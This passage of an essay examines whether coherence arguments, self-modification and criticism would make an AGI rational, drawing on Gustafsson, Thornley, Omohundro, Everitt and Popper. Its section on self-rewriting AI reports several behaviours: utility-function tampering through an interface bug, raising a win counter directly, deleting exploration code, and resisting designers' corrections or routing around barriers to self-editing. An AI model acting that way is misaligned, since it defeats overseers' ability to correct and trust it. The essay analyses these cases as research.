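Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that works on people who think ahead. The dean makes her up to three offers, and the meeting ends when she accepts one. The first is to pay $1 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If she refuses all three, she keeps A without paying. Reasoning backwards, she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $1 to keep A. She prefers A to B by more than $1, so she pays.

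Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires more than non-circular preferences. In the table, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it prefers X to Y. The gamble pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is between 0 and 1. The last column follows Gustafsson's arguments.

| Axiom | Requirement | Support from money pumps |
|---|---|---|
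| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Strong against circles, but the argument for the full axiom assumes completeness |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Strong against outright reversals, but the argument for the full axiom assumes completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | No certain loss |

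Many people violate independence. In Yudkowsky's version of an experiment devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin flip first decides whether the person gets the option they chose or nothing.

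Suppose someone with both preferences holds a ticket for the 90% gamble, which counts only if the coin lands heads. If it does, a dealer will offer to exchange the ticket for a guaranteed $1 million. She knows she would accept, which would turn her present 45% chance of $5 million into a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% chance, so she pays the dealer a penny before the toss to withdraw the offer. But she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the exchange.

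Continuity is different because violating it need not lead to a certain loss. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay the same fixed sum to avoid a one-in-ten risk of death or a one-in-a-trillion risk. Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as a money pump, but the payment does buy a little safety. Bales (2025) argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that an AGI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might violate continuity without giving anyone an easy way to take its money.

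### Preferences with gaps

Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness, the axiom that Thornley (2023) attacks in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley says that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument about AGI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from the axioms without mentioning exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve exploitation but constrain only an agent's credences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real basis of the argument, concerns avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

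Completeness forbids what Thornley calls preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two equal piles of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one side would make her prefer that side. But she may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg or taken away from it. Having to choose between two options therefore doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because its choice may not reveal a preference.

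A gap in her preferences can cost her money. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. She prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. A dealer offers her B for it, and she may accept, since she does not prefer A. He then offers her A− for B, and she may accept that too, which would leave her with the egg again and a dollar poorer.

Her preferences permit both trades, but they don't require her to make either. Thornley suggests that she follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, so she refuses A− and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

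Thornley proves that the policy never forces her to act against a preference, assuming that she knows which trades are coming, reasons backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between two other options, D and E. The policy forbids D because she likes it less than A. This forces her to act against a preference only if she prefers D to E. But then she likes E less than A as well, so if she had thought ahead she would have kept A. If she didn't know which trades were coming, she could get stuck. For example, if she swapped the egg for a sealed envelope and found that it entitled her only to the egg minus $1 or the egg minus $2, the policy would forbid both.

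Gustafsson thinks that options she has already lost should not affect her choice. Once she holds the album, the chance to keep the egg for free is gone, and nothing is wrong with taking A−. Her mistake was to give up the egg when she might later accept A−, so she should be cautious at the first trade. But a dealer can exploit this caution with four offers, made in order until she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
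2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for free. But she might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album minus $1, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the album. So she would take the album at the third offer. The second offer would then be a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg minus $2, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she pays the $1.

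Thornley's policy also protects against this money pump. If she follows it, she won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, and she won't pay for the album after refusing it for free. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of following a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He agrees that a requirement to follow this policy would block his argument for completeness, but he finds it hard to see why abandoning the plan would be irrational if one has no preference for following it.

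That may be a good reply about what rationality requires, but it doesn't help predict what an AGI will do. An AGI that follows the policy for any reason, such as its designers having built it that way, will not lose its money, provided it can remember what it has turned down. Thornley is therefore right that the threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect an AGI to have complete preferences.

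The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist is less important than it looks. A commenter on Thornley's post proved a small one. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two states of the world, and nobody can take money from it by leading it through a series of moves back to where it started. Then if it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it would not pay to move from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cyclic preferences, and the commenter agreed that having a price for every move assumes completeness. They disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers were wrong to omit this assumption.

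### Whether exploiters have to exist

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require anyone like the dean to exist. He considers a set of preferences irrational everywhere if it would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation, because whether people are rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. But a prediction about AGI depends partly on whether exploiters exist, because an AGI with exploitable preferences won't lose money this way if it never meets one.

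Bales gives several reasons to doubt that an AGI would meet many exploiters. An exploiter has to know the AGI's preferences and be able to supply the things it has preferences about, such as a rare mineral. Someone in that position could often profit more simply, by lying to the AGI, threatening it, or using better knowledge of the stock market. Coherent preferences would not protect the AGI against any of these methods.

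But an inconsistent agent can waste resources even when no one exploits it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with a limited budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. A $1 million liver transplant would save one child, and a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people. If he buys the transplant instead of ten machines, he saves one life when the same money could have saved thirty. To avoid this waste, he has to act as if every life had the same price, even if he has no price in mind. He has to buy whatever saves lives for less and refuse whatever costs more, except when an item is too big for his remaining budget.

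An AGI that ran a hospital or divided up its own computing time would face choices like these every day, so the need to avoid waste is probably a stronger pressure towards coherence than the threat of exploitation. That pressure is still limited, because looking for waste also takes time.

Competition doesn't always remove inconsistency. Bales points out that company boards operate in fiercely competitive markets but decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The example is only suggestive, because such a split may be rare. A board can also refuse to reopen a settled vote, which protects it from exploitation much as Thornley's policy protects the owner of the egg.

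Greater intelligence may make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence, discussed by Stanovich, that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A creature that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales still expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to make an AGI more coherent than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is much weaker than the original one but better supported.

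Yudkowsky also acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that an AGI might still look coherent to people, because they would be no better than the AGI at spotting its remaining mistakes. If so, people could not easily exploit it, but a more capable AI might.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

The argument also concludes less than it seems to. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, provided that the function can rank whole histories of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* repeats the point. Take any agent, let h be the history that results from its actions, and define

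U(history) = 1 if the history is h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent has maximised U, even if it was a robot that only twitched. The academic who paid the dean $3 might likewise have wanted an afternoon of swapping contracts. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home with less money. Nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

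If an agent may value any history, knowing that an AGI maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. We also can't identify a money pump without knowing what the agent cares about. Gustafsson deals with this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. But this is a claim about which preferences are reasonable, and coherence was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. An AGI might also care about things that Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about.

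So we can't predict anything without knowing something about the AGI's goals, and the threat of exploitation can't give us that knowledge. If the AGI wants to save lives, the hospital example gives some idea of how it will spend money. Bales suggests that we might learn about its goals by studying current training methods, if the developers of AGI use descendants of them, or from reasons to expect simple goals.

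### Coherent certainty in a falsehood

Suppose an AGI does become perfectly coherent, and is certain it will never rain in London again. Its credence in rain tomorrow is 0 and its credence in no rain is 1. These sum to 1, so no bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever the weather. It will pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $1 if tomorrow is dry. The AGI loses the dollar if it rains but gets it back if the day is dry, so the loss isn't certain.

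Conditionalization will not correct the mistake, because it only rescales an agent's existing credences, and a credence of zero stays at zero. A forecast of storms will leave the AGI as certain as before. If it then sees rain, it has observed something it gave a probability of zero, and the rule does not specify what it should believe.

Wald's theorem sets a stricter standard, under which the AGI must give some credence to every possible state of the world. But a credence of one in a trillion is enough, and an AGI that gave rain that credence would make almost exactly the same bets as one that gave rain no credence.

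A bookmaker who has read the forecast could take a lot of money from this AGI. He could buy bets on rain from it for a cent each and collect $1 on each when it rained. Gustafsson doesn't count this as a money pump, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. Well-informed rivals would give the AGI a good reason to want accurate beliefs about the weather, but it could not get them by checking its credences for consistency.

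## Whether an AI that rewrites itself would remove its own errors

An AI that could rewrite its own program could look for its own mistakes instead of waiting for rivals to expose them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that nearly every advanced AI would do so. He expects self-improving systems to behave much like economists' rational agents, unless their designers act to prevent it.

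His argument starts with an AI that has a goal, such as winning at chess. A better search algorithm would help it win every later game, so improving its program is one of the most valuable things it can do. Rewriting is also dangerous, because a careless change to its goal could make it lose on purpose for the rest of its existence. The AI therefore has a reason to study itself carefully and to state its goal explicitly, as a utility function, before it changes anything. It also has a reason to make its choices maximise expected utility, since otherwise it can lose resources for nothing, as in a money pump.

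In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro says that an AI inspecting its own code can consider mistakes that nobody has exploited yet, whereas markets and natural selection only put pressure on mistakes that some competitor is already exploiting. This partly answers Bales's doubt about whether an AGI would meet many exploiters.

Omohundro adds that the AI will remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Suppose a bias wastes one hour of computing a year, and finding and testing a correction would take fifty hours. If the AI expects to run for ten years, it should keep the bias, because correcting it would save at most ten hours.

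Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, points out that Omohundro's argument assumes the AI is already rational enough. It has to foresee what a change to its program would do, compare the result with its goal, and act on the comparison. Even an AI that can do all this can judge improvements only by its present standards, which may be wrong.

### Where the rewriting stops

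*Why will an AGI be rational?*, a post on LessWrong, presents a more ambitious version of the argument. It represents all possible minds as points in a space, with the rational ones on a surface and people somewhere near it. Each time a mind rewrites itself, it moves to a new point. According to the post, these moves should eventually end at a fixed point, a "reflectively stable" mind that would not choose to change how it reasons.

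The post accepts that some fixed points are irrational, such as a mind with a strong irrational aversion to changing its irrationalities. But it calls these cases "somewhat artificial and much less numerous" and concludes that most self-modifying minds will become rational unless someone designs them not to.

The number of fixed points does not show how many minds end up at each, since most minds could end up at the same one even if there are many others. Irrational fixed points may also be common, because a mind can remain irrational without any special aversion to change if its ordinary standards meet their own criteria.

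*Metagoals Endowing* (2024) uses theorems about fixed points to design goals that would keep a self-modifying AGI stable but flexible. One of them, the contraction mapping theorem, gives a condition under which the starting point would not matter. If each round of rewriting at least halved the distance between any two minds, there would be exactly one fixed point, and every mind would approach it. After ten rounds, any two minds would be less than a thousandth of their original distance apart.

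Omohundro's own argument suggests that rewriting themselves would not make AIs alike. He expects AIs to protect their utility functions, so an AI built to win at chess and one built to prove theorems would keep different goals however often they rewrote themselves. If AIs protect their standards of evidence in the same way, they may never agree about the facts either. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* therefore advises designers to work out what a "nasty convergence" would look like and to avoid it.

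### An impatient agent that makes itself consistent

The main example in *Why will an AGI be rational?* is an agent with hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes it change its mind as rewards approach. Suppose it values a reward r that will arrive in D days at

V = r / (1 + D)

If the agent can have 50 now or 100 in three days, it compares 50 with 100/4 = 25 and takes the 50. If it can have 50 in ten days or 100 in thirteen, it compares 50/11 ≈ 4.5 with 100/14 ≈ 7.1 and prefers the 100. The second choice is the same as the first, seen from ten days earlier. When the smaller reward is two days away, the agent values both rewards at about 16.7, and from then on it prefers the 50.

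Today, the agent regards that future change of mind as a mistake. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes three ways to respond. A naive agent makes a new plan at every moment and keeps abandoning the old one. A sophisticated agent foresees its changes of mind and makes only plans its later selves will want to carry out. For example, it might accept a guaranteed 64 on day 13, worth about 4.6 today, because it knows it would end up with the 50 if it left the choice open. A pre-committed agent forces its later selves to follow today's plan.

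An agent that can rewrite itself can pre-commit without giving anything up. It weights rewards by their date instead of their delay, so that a reward on day t always has a weight of 1/(1 + t), with days counted from the rewrite. On day 10 it will still compare 4.5 with 7.1, so it will wait for the 100.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an agent that keeps its first day's discount weights, whatever they are, will never reverse a preference merely because time has passed. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, they must shrink by the same proportion each day, such as 10%, to avoid such reversals. As *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains, economists usually assume this constant rate, and almost all other kinds of discounting lead to inconsistency.

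The agent could therefore have become consistent by adopting the economists' discounting. But it judges the two rewrites by today's weights, and freezing those weights guarantees that it will make the choices it now considers best. Any other schedule would sometimes lead it to choose differently, which the agent would count as a loss.

Freezing the weights stops the reversals, but the agent is still very impatient about the days just after the rewrite. It still takes 50 now over 100 in three days. Suppose that on the first day it can spend savings of 50 or let them grow to 4,000 by day 99. It values the later 4,000 at only 4,000/100 = 40, so it spends the savings. The agent does become more patient, as the post predicts, but only after the savings are gone. By day 100, waiting three days lowers a reward's value by only about 3%.

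The result also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. If it had waited until day 9, the 50 would have been one day away and worth 25, and the 100 would have been four days away and worth 20, so it would have permanently fixed the opposite preference.

Someone who thinks rationality requires only coherence can accept all this, because on that view how much to care about the future is a matter of taste. But if steep discounting is itself irrational, the agent has made its error permanent.

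### Newcomb's problem and successor agents

A similar thing happens with an agent's theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega presents a player with two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega has filled the boxes before the player chooses.

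Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its acts would cause. Taking both boxes can't change what is in them, and it always brings $1,000 more than taking one. So the agent takes both. Omega will almost certainly have predicted this, in which case the agent leaves with $1,000.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself at seven o'clock, and Omega will examine its code at eight. The rewrite will cause Omega's prediction, so the agent turns itself into a successor that takes one box and gets $1 million. But suppose Omega examined the original agent at six and worked out what successor it would write. Nothing the agent does at seven can change a prediction made at six, so it has no reason to write a successor that gives up $1,000. The successor takes both boxes and gets only the $1,000.

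According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if Omega based its prediction on examining the successor, and two if Omega based it on examining the original agent. Any further agents the successor writes will also treat the moment of the first rewrite as special.

Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. If taking one box is right, the rewritten agent still makes its old error whenever Omega's prediction used information from before the rewrite. If taking both is right, the agent has deliberately made itself choose wrongly in future cases because doing so earns more money. On either view, the rewritten agent does not always choose correctly.

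Omohundro claims that AIs will protect their utility functions, but he accepts a related exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. Suppose retaliating against a thief would take more resources than it recovered. An AI that cares only about resources would not retaliate, and thieves who know this will rob it. The AI may therefore gain by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting thieves see the change.

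### An agent that learns the wrong lesson from failure

Standards of evidence can protect themselves even more completely than standards of choice. One simple rule for learning from experience was proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a method has succeeded s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of success next time of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Imagine an agent that expects the future to be unlike the past. It counts failures where Laplace counted successes, so its probability is

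(n − s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose this agent's way of forecasting has failed 98 times in a row, and Laplace's would have succeeded every time. The agent considers rewriting itself to use Laplace's rule. Its own formula gives its present method a 99% chance of working next time and Laplace's a 1% chance, so it keeps its present method. If the failures continue, then after 998 of them it will be 99.9% sure that its method will work next time.

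Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, this one can be perfectly coherent and never correct its error. It would still fix a bug in its arithmetic or buy a faster processor, so an observer who saw such improvements might expect it to correct its main error eventually.

An ordinary reasoner approves of her own method too. She expects induction to keep working because it has worked in the past. An agent's approval of its own standards therefore can't show whether they are good.

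No engineer would intentionally build an AI that learned like this, and tests would quickly expose one. Weaker versions are more plausible. For example, a system that trusts reports more when they agree with its existing beliefs may use those same reports to check whether it trusts them too much, and conclude that it doesn't.

### Which agents rewrite themselves safely

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turn Omohundro's claim about protecting goals into a mathematical question. At each step, an agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent.

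| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present policy or its new one | Rewrites its utility function so that everything counts as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy, even after a rewrite | Doesn't care whether it rewrites itself, and may damage itself |
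| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever policy it will have then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present utility function |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum, by typing a certain command as its move. A hedonistic agent will do this because it will then receive maximum utility whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent will refuse because it judges the future by its current utility function, which values winning, and it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win.

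Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally in the situations that actually arise. But they calculate what is optimal from the agent's own beliefs. The proof therefore also covers a realistic agent that expects the future to be unlike the past. If that agent starts out maximising expected utility perfectly, all its later versions will make the choices that are optimal given its perverse beliefs.

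They mention another problem, which may be more serious in practice. Exploring usually looks worse to a realistic agent than carrying on as before, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If engineers added code to make the agent with the dogmatic prior occasionally try other actions, the agent would have a strong reason to delete that code, even though it could have corrected the agent's error.

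Real agents don't maximise expected utility perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens to agents that are slightly imperfect. In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by a further factor of γ. If γ is 0.9, the most total discounted utility it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

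Take an agent with accurate beliefs and the right goals that sometimes chooses options slightly worse than the best, by up to ε in expected utility. When it chooses a successor, a loss of δ at step t matters to it now only as γ^(t−1) × δ. It may therefore accept any successor for which that product is no more than ε. The possible loss at step t is

δ = ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

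If ε is 0.01, the agent initially loses at most a thousandth of the available value. The possible loss then grows about tenfold every 22 steps, and after 66 steps it reaches 10, which is all the available value. In effect, the agent may accept a successor that will become useless on a distant date, because that date hardly seems to matter today.

Other imperfections do not grow. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount rates. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utilities can make the agent lose up to 0.2 of a possible 10 units of utility, and the same error in the beliefs can make it lose up to about 1.7. These limits are the same at every step because such an agent never accepts a rewrite that looks worse by its nearly correct standards, and for the same reason nothing in the model makes the errors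 shrink.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. That probably includes most designers, who may make an agent discount the future only because long-term planning takes too much computation.

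### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A cautious AI might rewrite itself only when it could prove that the new version would act well. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which may change any part of its code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examine whether such an AI could approve a successor much like itself, and find a difficulty they call the Löbian obstacle.

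Suppose the AI reasons in a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when T proves that an action is safe. Its proposed successor would search for proofs faster but follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI has to prove in T that all the successor's actions will be safe. Because the successor will act only on proofs in T, the AI needs to establish, for each action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

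A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S", then T can already prove S. The AI could therefore trust the successor only about actions that the AI could have proved safe without the successor's help. It could not give the general approval that would let the successor find actions the AI had never considered.

The simplest case is the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", T could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

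The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites the sequence reaches T and can go no further, and each version can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regard these as only a partial solution.

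The obstacle affects AIs that insist on proof. People trust the judgement they will have tomorrow without proving anything about it, and an AI could likewise accept a successor that was very probably safe. But small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 99.9% chance of being harmless, the chance that a thousand rewrites are all harmless is about 37%. To be 99% sure that all thousand are harmless, the AI would need to be about 99.999% sure of each one.

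Even a proof would not correct the AI's assumptions. If T contains a false axiom about the world, the AI may prove that a harmful successor is safe, and the successor will keep using the same axiom.

### When outside feedback breaks the circle

The agent that expects the future to be unlike the past gets plenty of feedback, but it interprets every failure using the same rule that caused it. Feedback can correct a faulty standard only if something other than that standard determines how to respond to the results. Suppose an engineer runs a hundred agents with different rules, including this one, and keeps the ten whose forecasts have been most accurate. She will soon eliminate this agent. But she is using induction herself when she expects the best forecasters to keep doing well, so the correction depends on her standards being better than the agent's.

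An AI that rewrites itself can sometimes remove its own errors. If a chess program values a knight above a queen, but chooses between versions of itself by the number of games they win, it will drop the bad value. This works because it can count wins without using the value it is testing. If it instead scored each version by the value it gives the pieces left at the end, it would keep preferring versions that saved their knights.

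The program's goal also has to be winning, not just having a high count of wins. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win register. It can do that without playing, by adding to the register directly. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world. But a realistic agent whose goal depends on what it observes might still change the program that reports the results. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule this out.

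Some errors never show up in results. No experiment can show how much the impatient agent ought to value a reward on day 99. In Newcomb's problem, an engineer who kept the richest agents would favour those that take one box even when Omega made its prediction before the rewrite. A defender of causal decision theory would reply that Omega rewards a disposition to choose irrationally. More rounds of the game would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about who gets the money.

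Feedback can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Researchers commonly build on the versions that score best on programming tests, assuming that good programmers will also be good at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues find that the two abilities don't always go together, so a version with a mediocre score may lead to better successors than the current top scorer. They propose a measure inspired by the biological clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

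Outside correction also works only if the AI keeps allowing it. A realistic agent has a reason to resist changes to its utility function, even if its designers wrote it incorrectly. Omohundro doubts that barriers around an AI's code would stop it from changing itself, because it would treat them as another problem to solve. If designers gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the editing. So designers would have to correct the AI's standards before it could protect them, or give it a goal that made it want to be corrected.

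## Criticism, education and culture as sources of rationality

People seldom correct their worst mistakes without help, such as a colleague pointing out a flaw or a teacher explaining a better method. An AGI that lived among people or other AGIs could get the same help. Popper made this kind of help the core of his account of rationality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he first required scientific theories to be open to refutation by observation. That standard was too strict for ethics or philosophy, so outside science he replaced refutation with criticism.

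### Rationality as a readiness to listen

For Popper, a rational person will tell an opponent "I may be wrong and you may be right", and expects that the two of them can get nearer the truth if they try. Lam (2007), in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism*, traces the formula to an encounter shortly before Hitler took power in 1933, when a young Nazi told Popper that he didn't argue, he shot.

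Lam also explains the logic of criticism. The critic derives a consequence from a theory and looks for a contradiction with something else there is reason to accept. If the consequence is false, something in the theory must be false too. For example, the doctor who thinks a positive screening test makes cancer 90% likely should expect about 88 of every 98 women who test positive to have cancer. If the hospital's records show that only 9 do, she has made a mistake somewhere, although the records don't determine what she should believe instead.

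She might never look at the records unless somebody challenged her. Popper (1945) therefore argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that rationalism needs social institutions to protect freedom of criticism, and that rationalists have something like a moral obligation to support them. He had seen a political party suppress criticism. *The Ethical Roots of Karl Popper's Epistemology* (Artigas, 1997) describes how he did odd jobs for Austria's communists in 1919, when he was sixteen. The leaders reversed their opinions when a telegram arrived from Moscow. They told him that the party could make mistakes but nobody could criticise them openly, because the revolution depended on unity. Then police shot several young workers at a demonstration that the party had supported, and Popper realised that he had never seriously examined the theory for which they had died. The party's members could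 presumably reason as well as anyone, but its rules stopped their criticisms from having any effect.

### Why argument can't compel anyone to listen

Popper admitted that argument alone can't make anyone adopt this attitude. Many earlier rationalists had held that people should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience supports. Popper objected, as Lam explains, that neither argument nor experience supports this principle, so by its own standard it should be discarded. Popper's version doesn't demand support for every belief, but it still needs a starting point other than argument, because someone who gives no weight to arguments won't be persuaded by an argument for listening to them. He called this starting point "an irrational faith in reason", a phrase that *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) examines at length.

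Popper considered the choice a moral one, and thought arguments could help by showing what each option would lead to. He believed that people who give up on argument end up settling disputes by violence. Cornelissen objects that picturing the consequences is not enough, because the chooser also needs a standard for judging them. The young Nazi, for example, probably understood what shooting would lead to.

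Popper's student William Bartley wanted to avoid the appeal to faith, because if rationalists begin with an arbitrary commitment, a religious believer can say that his own is no worse. Watkins, in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*, states the problem as whether anyone can hold rationalism in a way that meets its own requirements. Bartley answered that a rationalist should hold every belief open to criticism, including the belief that one should do this. This demand for openness meets its own standard, because people can and do criticise it, whereas the old demand for proof fails its own standard because nobody can prove it.

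The philosopher Antoni Diller doubts that this is an improvement. In *Pancritical rationalism* (2015), he points out that Popper had already written that any assumption can, in principle, be criticised. He also thinks the moral decision is one of the best parts of Popper's view, because taking criticism seriously involves an almost daily struggle against the wish to dismiss irritating arguments. Bartley saw nothing wrong with someone adopting his position arbitrarily, for example by tossing yarrow stalks.

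Meeting its own standard is also a weak reason to accept a position. The rule "believe whatever is in this book" meets its own standard if the book contains the rule. Bartley could reply that believers in the book don't allow criticism of it, but they never accepted that they should allow it. His argument does show that an AGI with a critical attitude could keep it without being inconsistent, but it gives no reason to expect an AGI to have that attitude in the first place. If Popper is right, arguments could persuade an AGI to adopt the attitude only if the AGI already gave arguments some weight.

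### Ideas that survive by preventing criticism

An AGI that started out willing to listen might also lose that willingness because of ideas it picked up later. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch explains how such ideas spread. A meme is an idea that people copy from one another. To last, it has to make its holders act on it, and other people have to work it out from what they see and hear. A meme can survive this process repeatedly in two ways. People may keep a rational meme because it is useful or true and still seems so when they criticise it. They keep an anti-rational meme because it makes them unable or unwilling to criticise it.

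Suppose a village believes that its healer's cures work only for people who never doubt them. When a patient dies, the neighbours conclude that he doubted. Anyone who starts to question the cures fears that her own illness will return, so she stops questioning them. She can still think clearly about farming, the weather or the healer's prices. The belief interferes with her thinking only when that thinking could lead her to reject it, which is why a generally intelligent mind can hold such ideas for a lifetime.

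Small differences in how accurately people copy an idea have large effects over many generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of altering a custom, its chance of lasting a hundred generations unchanged is about 37%. If fear of novelty cuts the risk to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. Eventually, most of the old customs that survive will be ones people were afraid to change. Deutsch concludes that faithful copying over such periods requires people to suppress attempts at improvement. He calls a society static if this suppression is so effective that its members see no change in their lifetimes.

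His main example is the long prehistoric period in which creative people made almost no progress. From this he also infers that the ability to create ideas evolved because it helped people to copy what their elders already knew. If it had evolved because innovation helped them, there should have been rapid progress as soon as they had it, but a typical generation gained nothing from new inventions.

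### Whether small populations explain the stasis

Anthropologists have proposed a less sinister explanation, which is that there were too few people. In 2004 Joseph Henrich published a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners surpass it by luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

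Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and β measures how widely the learners' results vary. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the statistical distribution Henrich chose. Skill grows only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β for some simple craft, the group needs about 620 learners to keep it. For a harder craft, with α nine times β, it needs about 4,500. A group of 4,000 would keep the first and gradually lose the second, even if everybody welcomed new ideas. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants seem to have stopped catching fish and making bone tools and warm fitted clothing.

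Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many groups that exchange members. The important variables in their version are how densely people live and how often they move between groups. Complex tools and ornaments appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago, later disappeared, and became common in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. Powell and his colleagues used genetic estimates of past populations to calculate that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been 90,000 years ago. They concluded that population could explain the timing without any change in people's brains.

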